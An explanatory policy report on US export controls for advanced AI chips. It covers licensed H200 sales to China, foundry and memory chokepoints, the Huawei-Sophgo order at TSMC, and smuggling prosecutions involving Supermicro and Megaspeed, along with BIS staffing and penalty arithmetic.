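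Together with smaller approvals for Baidu and the carmaker BYD, these come to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, for companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The approvals look somewhat less careless in light of when the companies were listed. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025 but did not formally relist the other three until June 2026, after Commerce had approved their licenses.

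In about six months, the government approved more computing power than smugglers are thought to have moved to China in several years. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the 879,000 approved chips would have at least 879,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

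Most of the approved chips do not seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that buyers had received none by May. At a House hearing on July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler called the amount shipped so far "a very small quantity of chips," Forkast reports. Sales then picked up once China allowed them, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200s for China in the three months to October. If each sold for $25,000 to $40,000, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved by May. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including licensed ones. These figures do not cover AMD, so the total delivered is uncertain.

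Smuggled and licensed chips can add equally to China's computing power, but they raise different policy problems. Smuggling evades government controls, and the remedies are better investigators, tracking and customer checks. With the H200s, the enforcement system worked as intended. Exporters applied for licenses, officials turned down most of the chips they requested, and Nvidia waited for permission. If the approvals were a mistake, the remedy would be a change in policy, since tracking devices would not help.

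Through licensing, BIS also learns the buyer's name and the quantity, and gets a description of the security at the site. According to FDD (2026), Kessler said that Chinese buyers had to agree to inspections before they could buy H200s, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. This information does little to keep China behind, because the chips add to China's total computing power wherever they are. It would be much more useful under a system meant to stop large unlicensed training runs, because inspectors would first need to know where the chips were.

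### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The H200 decision led Congress to look for ways to limit BIS's discretion. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would have required the government to notify Congress before any sale to adversaries of chips at least as capable as the H20, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In January 2026, Mast's committee approved a stronger version that kept the congressional review and added a ban of at least two years on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

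The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, welcomed the new "restricted" tier for the most powerful chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He had introduced his own bill, which would have banned H200 sales as well.

The bill gained momentum in November, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet. Congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill, both chambers still had to pass it, and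 the White House could still press for changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to remove a measure that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

The ban's duration is also unclear. Eastland reports that the bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban. Both say it would also limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

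Even an 18-month ban would make the rules harder to change. US export control law lets BIS change them without advance notice or public comment, and the H200 rule took effect the day it was published. An administration could currently allow Blackwell sales the same way, but under the bill it would have to wait for the ban to expire or persuade Congress to change the law. The ban would not settle the H200 question, because those chips are a generation older than Blackwell.

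## Factories: lithography, processors, memory and packaging

US law covers chips made in Taiwan because the factories there depend on American tools. The same dependence lets a government act before a chip is finished, by controlling the lithography machines, processor wafers, memory and packaging needed to make it. These four inputs differ in how long a rival would need to catch up and in how much a regulator could learn by monitoring them.

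### Lithography

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Each drop turns into plasma and gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers in the best DUV machines. The shorter wavelength prints finer lines, but air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost perfectly smooth mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes those mirrors and other specialists supply other parts, so a competitor would have to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML.

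It is hard to say how long a rival would need to develop advanced lithography machines. China has the strongest reason to try, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to succeed until after 2030.

EUV lithography machines are easy to track. Each is about as big as a bus and costs well over $100 million. Only a handful of chipmakers own any, and ASML's engineers install and service them. But a list of the machines would reveal little about AI chips, because chipmakers also use them to make phone processors and memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), customers short of memory have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

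Control over EUV also works slowly. Refusing to sell a machine reduces a foundry's output some years later and doesn't affect the machines it already has. Not every AI chip needs EUV. A foundry can make somewhat older designs with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more.

### Processor wafers

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 7 or 3 nanometers. A smaller number means more transistors per square millimeter, though it no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a process from its 5-nanometer generation, and Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, will use a 3-nanometer process.

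Epoch AI estimates that TSMC still makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. Samsung also uses EUV machines but has remained far behind, so having the right machines is not enough to compete. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and a foundry learns to avoid defects largely by making many wafers. China's SMIC, which can't get EUV machines, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030.

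A regulator with access to TSMC's records could see how many wafers each customer ordered and how large the dies were. Picking out the AI chips would be harder because most advanced wafers are for phones, computers and networking equipment. A wafer fits about 63 dies the size of the H100's, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 1,600 wafers if no dies were defective, or roughly 0.05% of a year's supply.

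### Memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches vertical channels through memory dies, fills them with copper, grinds the silicon until it is tens of microns thick and stacks the dies 8 or 12 high. One bad die or connection can ruin a stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Chinese makers will supply about 1% of the world's usable HBM, and their products are about two generations behind.

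Memory is probably the hardest of the four chokepoints to monitor. TSMC makes a processor die to one customer's design, but an HBM stack is a fairly standard product. It is small, can be stored for years, and can be sold through distributors long before anyone decides which chip it will go into. Two distributors of Samsung's memory have allegedly smuggled HBM to China. Epoch AI estimated the amount from sudden jumps in the distributors' monthly revenue, and calls the result "highly uncertain and speculative."

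### Packaging

Packaging comes last and joins the most expensive parts, so a mistake can waste both working processors and memory. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS packaging capacity.

Packaging is probably the easiest of the four steps for a rival to learn. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging output from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. China already has large packaging companies and can import many of the tools it needs for more advanced methods. Refusing to package a chip may therefore be a weaker threat than refusing to make its processor.

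Packaging, however, is the best place to count AI chips, because CoWoS is used for little else. The table shows how much of each component went to the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), according to Epoch AI. The supply figures cover components that went into chips made in 2025.

| Component | World supply | Share used by the four designers | Time before the chip ships |
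| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced processor wafers (3 to 5 nanometers) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% | about 16 weeks |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% | at least 8 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% | about 8 weeks |

### Which step held back production

A government that wants to limit output quickly should look for the scarcest component, since buyers can't get more of it elsewhere. That component has changed within a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. After TSMC expanded, the designers' share fell to between 80% and 85%, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

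Memory then became the main limit. New chips need much more of it; Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using almost the entire HBM supply, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

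Processor wafers were also in heavy demand, but AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers and other customers. Being able to shift wafers between customers also helps a barred buyer, whose order is small relative to the market. Wafers may become scarcer as AI chips move to the 3-nanometer process.

### Counting chips before they ship

A regulator that counted processor dies when TSMC makes them would have about 16 weeks' notice before the finished chips ship. If Nvidia produces 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, about 7 million will be between finished wafer and delivery at any moment. Counting at packaging instead would give about eight weeks' notice, covering 3.5 million.

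Counting at both points would be better still. The number of good dies that leave the foundry should match the number that arrive for packaging, and each finished chip should contain a known number of memory stacks. Defects complicate the count because someone could record working chips as scrap and sell them, so inspectors would need to check what happens to rejects.

Outsiders can't estimate the CoWoS supply accurately enough. Epoch AI's range is about 7% wide, while the tolerable leakage was 0.45% in the example of a regime meant to prevent any unlicensed cluster of 100,000 H100e. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so a government would need the power to demand its records.

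Even so, rough public estimates can show a very large anomaly. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four American designers. Epoch AI notes that this fits reports of Chinese companies stockpiling before new US controls. Nobody calculated this share until the memory was already in China.

### Huawei's order at TSMC

Counting wafers would not have stopped the best-known failure of factory control, because TSMC had recorded the wafers involved as an ordinary order from another company.

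TSMC has not been allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometer wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The wafers held processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company, but Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, according to TRT Global's *США требуют от Тайваня прекратить поставку чипов Китаю*, a Russian-language article based on Reuters reporting. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US Commerce Department.

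Epoch AI does not give the number of dies, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. At the commonly quoted price of about $10,000 per 7-nanometer wafer, $500 million would buy about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the Ascend's (665 square millimeters), so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million. If half to three-quarters of those worked, Huawei got 2 to 3 million usable dies.

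Huawei's output suggests a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 the company made 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one such die each, and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two. If 20% of dies were lost in packaging, those chips would have required about 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of those dies, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to build another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that China had illicitly made "millions of chips" at TSMC.

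Epoch AI's production figures imply that a 910C has about 0.8 H100e of computing power, or 0.4 per die. With the same packaging losses, 2 to 3 million dies would provide roughly 640,000 to 960,000 H100e. As much computing power may thus have leaked through one foundry's sales to a single customer as through several years of chip smuggling, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100e.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain 7-nanometer AI designs to Chinese customers, according to Capacity's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of 7nm AI chips to China*. It did so by letter, which lets the government impose a license requirement on one company without first writing a new rule. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies in China and Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. The Dutch technology site Tweakers, citing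 Reuters, reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### The memory to go with the dies

Huawei's processor dies were of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On December 2, 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM that took effect around the end of the year, and Chinese companies used the weeks in between to buy it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China that December, worth about $1.4 billion.

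Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight of these stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. Most of the memory was an older type that doesn't fit Huawei's newest design, but Huawei could pair it with the TSMC dies. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

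TSMC should have refused the Sophgo order, but Samsung's sales of this memory were legal until the controls took effect. Better customer checks would therefore not have prevented the stockpiling in December 2024. The government could have prevented much of it by making the memory controls effective on the day it announced them, although buyers who expected new controls could still have started earlier.

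### A rule that presumes the worst

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already given foundries a list of warning signs in 2023. A chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, for example, was likely to need a license, however the customer described it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Some controlled chips have fewer than 50 billion transistors. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and the files don't clearly show how fast the chip will be. If another company does the packaging, the customer can have a harmless-looking die built into something more powerful.

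The 2025 rule, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that a processor made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below is an AI chip under 3A090.a, and so needs a license. It can overcome the presumption if it has a reliable source for the chip's real characteristics:

- **The designer is approved.** BIS began with a list of 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, whose statements about their own chips a foundry may accept.
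- **The designer is authorized.** This status was for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.
- **A trusted company does the packaging.** The foundry itself, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

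The transistor test is useful because the foundry can apply it without the customer's help. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. For TSMC's 7-nanometer process that number is roughly 90 million, so an Ascend die of 665 square millimeters would count as about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Under this test, TSMC would have had to treat Sophgo's order as one for AI chips even if it believed everything Sophgo said.

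The count covers all the processor dies in the finished package. A designer can't order dies of 20 billion transistors and have a trusted packager join two of them, because the total would be 40 billion.

For authorized designers, the foundry must also fill in a questionnaire, with questions such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because there are far fewer of them than of the designers and packagers they work with.

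### Why it went largely unenforced

TSMC seems to have taken the rule seriously at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China*, from January 31, 2025, it refused to ship products of 16 nanometers and below unless an approved packaging company certified them. Many Chinese designers responded by moving their packaging to approved companies.

The government did much less. McGuire told ChinaTalk that "for various arcane regulatory reasons" the foundry rule had not been in effect and the Commerce Department had not enforced it. The most likely reason is that BIS put the rule's worldwide license requirement in a provision that the AI Diffusion Rule had created a few days earlier. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also undercut that requirement, although it never repealed the foundry rule itself.

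The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to treat the foundry rule as law. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026.

TSMC could still overcome the presumption for certain Chinese designs by examining them and concluding that they were outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. A person with direct knowledge said that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 2026, two years after the Huawei discovery. The terms on which TSMC made those chips are unknown, so the chips may have been legal.

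### Fewer ways out

The rule of November 19, 2026, removes the packaging route for many designers. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in a destination on the older control lists, or in Singapore or the four other countries the rule added, a foundry or approved packager can no longer clear the designer's chips by confirming their transistor count. Instead, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized, according to The National Law Review (2026). No mainland Chinese company is on the approved list, and Chinese-owned companies can't qualify for either status, so their only remaining option is a license.

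The new rule also requires a license for AI chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going. BIS placed this requirement in a different part of the regulations, so it no longer depends on the Diffusion Rule.

Within days, TSMC told staff to stop affected orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customers had licenses, The Straits Times reports. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips don't need HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC now looks at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in the United States, Europe or Japan.

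The presumption covers far more than AI chips, because phones, televisions and cars also contain chips made on these processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back shipments to some designers outside China while it checked them. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, now needs a license to have TSMC make a phone processor. The government will probably approve such licenses, but waiting for them could delay production, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which cites the Financial Times. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't become authorized because of where they are based, so any that BIS has not already approved need a license.

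These drawbacks follow from choosing a test that is easy to apply. A foundry always knows which process it used and can measure a die, but it can't verify what the buyer intends to do with the chip. BIS could reduce the disruption by approving more designers quickly, but each approval requires a review by several agencies, and a hurried review would bring back some of the risk.

### What a factory can know about its customer

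A foundry can't reliably know its true customer. TSMC can check who signed an order, who owns that company on paper and where the wafers go next, but it has no dependable way to tell whether the company designed the chip or is ordering it for someone else. TSMC also has a financial reason to accept a suspicious customer with $500 million to spend, although a possible fine of twice that amount should make it investigate more carefully.

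A foundry can refuse to make large, advanced dies for anyone the government has not vetted. This is much easier, and it should work fairly well for processors. As McGuire notes, few companies make AI chips at TSMC, and the legitimate ones were already on the approved list. Another company like Sophgo would have to get onto that list, obtain a license or pass as an authorized designer in an allied country. The last route looks the most promising for a front company, since authorization has depended largely on the designer's location, ownership and answers to the foundry. That route becomes harder after December 31, 2026, when a designer can stay authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

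Memory has no equivalent safeguard, because HBM makers sell a standard part and can't recognize a forbidden chip by its size or design. They have to rely on knowing the buyer, who may be a distributor rather than the final user.

Vetting designers also does nothing about chips once an approved designer has sold them. The servers that US prosecutors say a front company bought for $2.5 billion contained genuine Nvidia chips, which would have passed any check at the foundry.

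## Sale and shipping: how chips are diverted and how diversion is policed

Buyers divert chips when they send them on to another customer or country without the required license. Once Nvidia has sold its chips, preventing this is mostly the job of server makers, distributors, freight companies and banks, and most of them earn more if the sale goes ahead.

### Who checks what

An H100 may be sold several times before it is used. The table traces one that a small cloud company in Malaysia buys through a distributor. Some of the checks are required by law, and others follow from warning signs that BIS published in May 2025. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, discusses those signs.

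| Step | Who should check | What they should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia sells to a server maker | Nvidia | Who the final buyer of a high-end server is, and where the buyer will use it |
| The server maker sells to a distributor | The server maker's compliance staff | Whether the destination or buyer requires a license |
| The distributor sells to the cloud company | The distributor | Whether the buyer has a business history and enough power, cooling and space |
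| The buyer pays | The banks | Whether the money comes from the buyer or from an unrelated company |
| The servers travel | The freight forwarder and customs | Whether the contents, route and final recipient are plausible |
| The servers arrive | Nvidia, the server maker and BIS | Whether the servers are there, and whether they stay |

Nvidia makes buyers of its high-end servers certify how and where they will use them and agree to in-person inspections, according to GZERO Media. But Nvidia and the American server maker Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell.

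Having many sellers is a weakness in itself, because a smuggler needs only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose a front company tries ten distributors, each with an independent 80% chance of recognizing it. All ten would turn it away about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so it would get its chips about 89% of the time. If a single gatekeeper with the same skill handled every order, the front company would succeed only 20% of the time.

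Sellers could do better by pooling what they know. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could then spot a buyer that had approached ten distributors, even if each had seen only one ordinary order. The applications and reports that BIS now requires for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries provide some of this information.

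### The Supermicro prosecution

In the largest prosecution so far, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send Supermicro's servers to China without a license: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. Prosecutors say many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and from there to China in unmarked boxes. They give a specific amount for only a few weeks of this period, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.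 The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that "most" of what Company-1 ordered ended up in China.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed possible problems as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that the conspirators used false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space. For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. KION reports that one auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

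The conspirators allegedly used some of the same replicas when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases in December 2025. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it worked. Surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

If the allegations are true, the internal checks failed largely because a senior executive could interfere with them. Supermicro also had money at stake. Company-1 became one of its biggest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

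Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027, and that the servers went through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

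### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, bought far more hardware than Company-1. In 2023, the year it was founded, it joined Nvidia's cloud partner program, which gave it priority access to new chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

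The missing 50,000 are grounds for suspicion, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center. GZERO Media reports an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In 2025 they inspected its premises together with Singaporean officials and questioned Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The case became a scandal in November 2026 over reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang. US authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion China calls groundless.

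Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. For those 17 months, a supplier unaware of Nvidia's decision could have treated Megaspeed like any other Singapore company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay and asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

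BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. That is not a finding that diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Commerce and the Justice Department are conducting a criminal investigation, but prosecutors have not announced charges.

### Smaller cases in the United States and Taiwan

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced several cases as Operation Gatekeeper, and news reports often treat two of them as one. In one of the two, a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

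Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, of hiring workers in New Jersey to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. An undercover agent watched the relabeling on May 12, 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, with helping to hide the destination of mislabeled chips. Both were in custody when prosecutors announced the charges.

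Hsu's company should have been easy to recognize as a front. It had been inactive for ten years, had a vacant office and received more than $50 million in transfers that led back to China. But the sale needed no export license because it was domestic, from North Carolina to Texas. Hsu only had to acknowledge in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license. He then exported them under false descriptions. Commerce agents stopped one shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that his sentencing was set for February 2026.

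Morrison Foerster describes two other American cases with similarly obvious warning signs. In one, the defendants allegedly ordered AI chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no real role in the chip industry. In the other, the defendants founded ALX Solutions in California 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips they allegedly exported. ALX failed a BIS check in Singapore, so inspections can catch companies that haven't prepared for them.

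In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers, worth about $40 million, into China. At eight chips per server, that would be about 600 chips, a small fraction of what Company-1 bought. Jensen Huang had earlier said that such servers were too big to smuggle. According to GZERO Media, the New York Times reported that the alleged smugglers moved the servers with forklifts and shipping containers, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

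### Budget, staff and inspections

BIS had fewer than 200 special agents in late 2026, about a dozen of them overseas, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarized in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to raise the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30 (Axios, 2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the current number at 25, with more than 65 planned. The figure of 25 may include funded posts that BIS hasn't filled.

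The officers cover large areas. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, one was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and BIS was relying on computer systems from 2006 and 2008.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, 23% more than the year before, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. The request includes 290 more agents and would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, although Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts the enforcement share at about $255 million. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

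A larger budget doesn't guarantee more work on chips. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS used its largest recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office for securing communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

BIS has also been losing experienced staff. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left in 18 months, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement. The Commerce Department temporarily reassigned BIS agents to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick, reportedly three or four at a time. Commerce confirmed the assignments, citing threats against him. Three or four agents would be about 2% of the total, so the departures probably matter more. Commerce's inspector general began reviewing BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20, 2026.

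The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls end-use checks, in which an officer visits a recipient to see whether the company is genuine and has the goods, a critical part of the bureau's work. A dozen overseas officers could not visit every buyer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. By its measure, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has the computing power of about 20 H100s, so that output would fill about 1.15 million such servers. Even if only a quarter went abroad, there would be about 24,000 new servers per officer that year.

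An officer can check thousands of servers in one visit to a large data center. The officer has to confirm that the servers work and match the sales records, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly had replicas ready. Someone also has to return later, since a buyer can pass an inspection and then ship the servers.

Customs officers can detain cargo, but they can open only a few containers and must rely on paperwork for the rest. Foreign customs services may also have no duty to enforce American rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce them but does not want smugglers to use it as a conduit. Its authorities are investigating Megaspeed for possible false declarations. Wong added that Megaspeed's Nvidia chips never entered Singapore, so its customs officers could not have inspected them.

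Singapore is also investigating Supermicro and has complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro says it has been responsive.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a smuggler buys servers at list price and resells them in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much, the range that Epoch AI gives. On $100 million of servers, the markup is $50 million to $100 million. Suppose also that investigators later detect a quarter of such deals, which is Epoch AI's rough central guess. The expected fine equals the markup when:

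fine = markup ÷ chance of detection

The fine then has to be $200 million to $400 million, or 2 to 4 times the list value of the goods. The table gives the multiple for other detection rates.

| Chance of detection | Resale at 1.5 times list price | Resale at 2 times list price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 times list value | 10 times list value |
| 25% | 2 times list value | 4 times list value |
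| 50% | 1 times list value | 2 times list value |

US law allows a civil fine for each violation of up to twice the transaction's value or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. At the lower resale price, the maximum fine is just enough to cancel the markup. If the servers resell at double the list price, a smuggler who faces the maximum fine can still expect to gain $50 million on $100 million of servers. A criminal fine adds little on this scale. Yuan, for example, faces at most $1 million.

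The calculation probably overstates the smuggler's profit, because brokers, shippers and front companies take a share of the markup. It also assumes that investigators detect the deal only after the sale. Seizing servers in transit is much more effective, because the smuggler loses the purchase price as well as the markup. Even without fines, seizing a third of the servers would eliminate the profit if the rest sold at 1.5 times list price, and seizing half would eliminate it at twice list price.

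BIS's export penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In his July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) called penalties under the previous administration "anemic" and said that the 2026 total had already doubled by July. But the 2025 total for all export violations was less than the $510 million worth of servers that the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

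The largest recent fines were over products other than AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Bosch settled for $36 million over microelectronics and car software. Cadence paid a $95 million civil penalty over design software and forfeited another $45 million. If the forfeited money was roughly what Cadence earned from the illegal sales, the civil penalty was about twice that, close to the legal maximum.

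These companies could pay, but prosecutors said Hao Global had virtually no assets. Even a fine of ten times the goods' value is useless against a shell company whose owner has moved the money.

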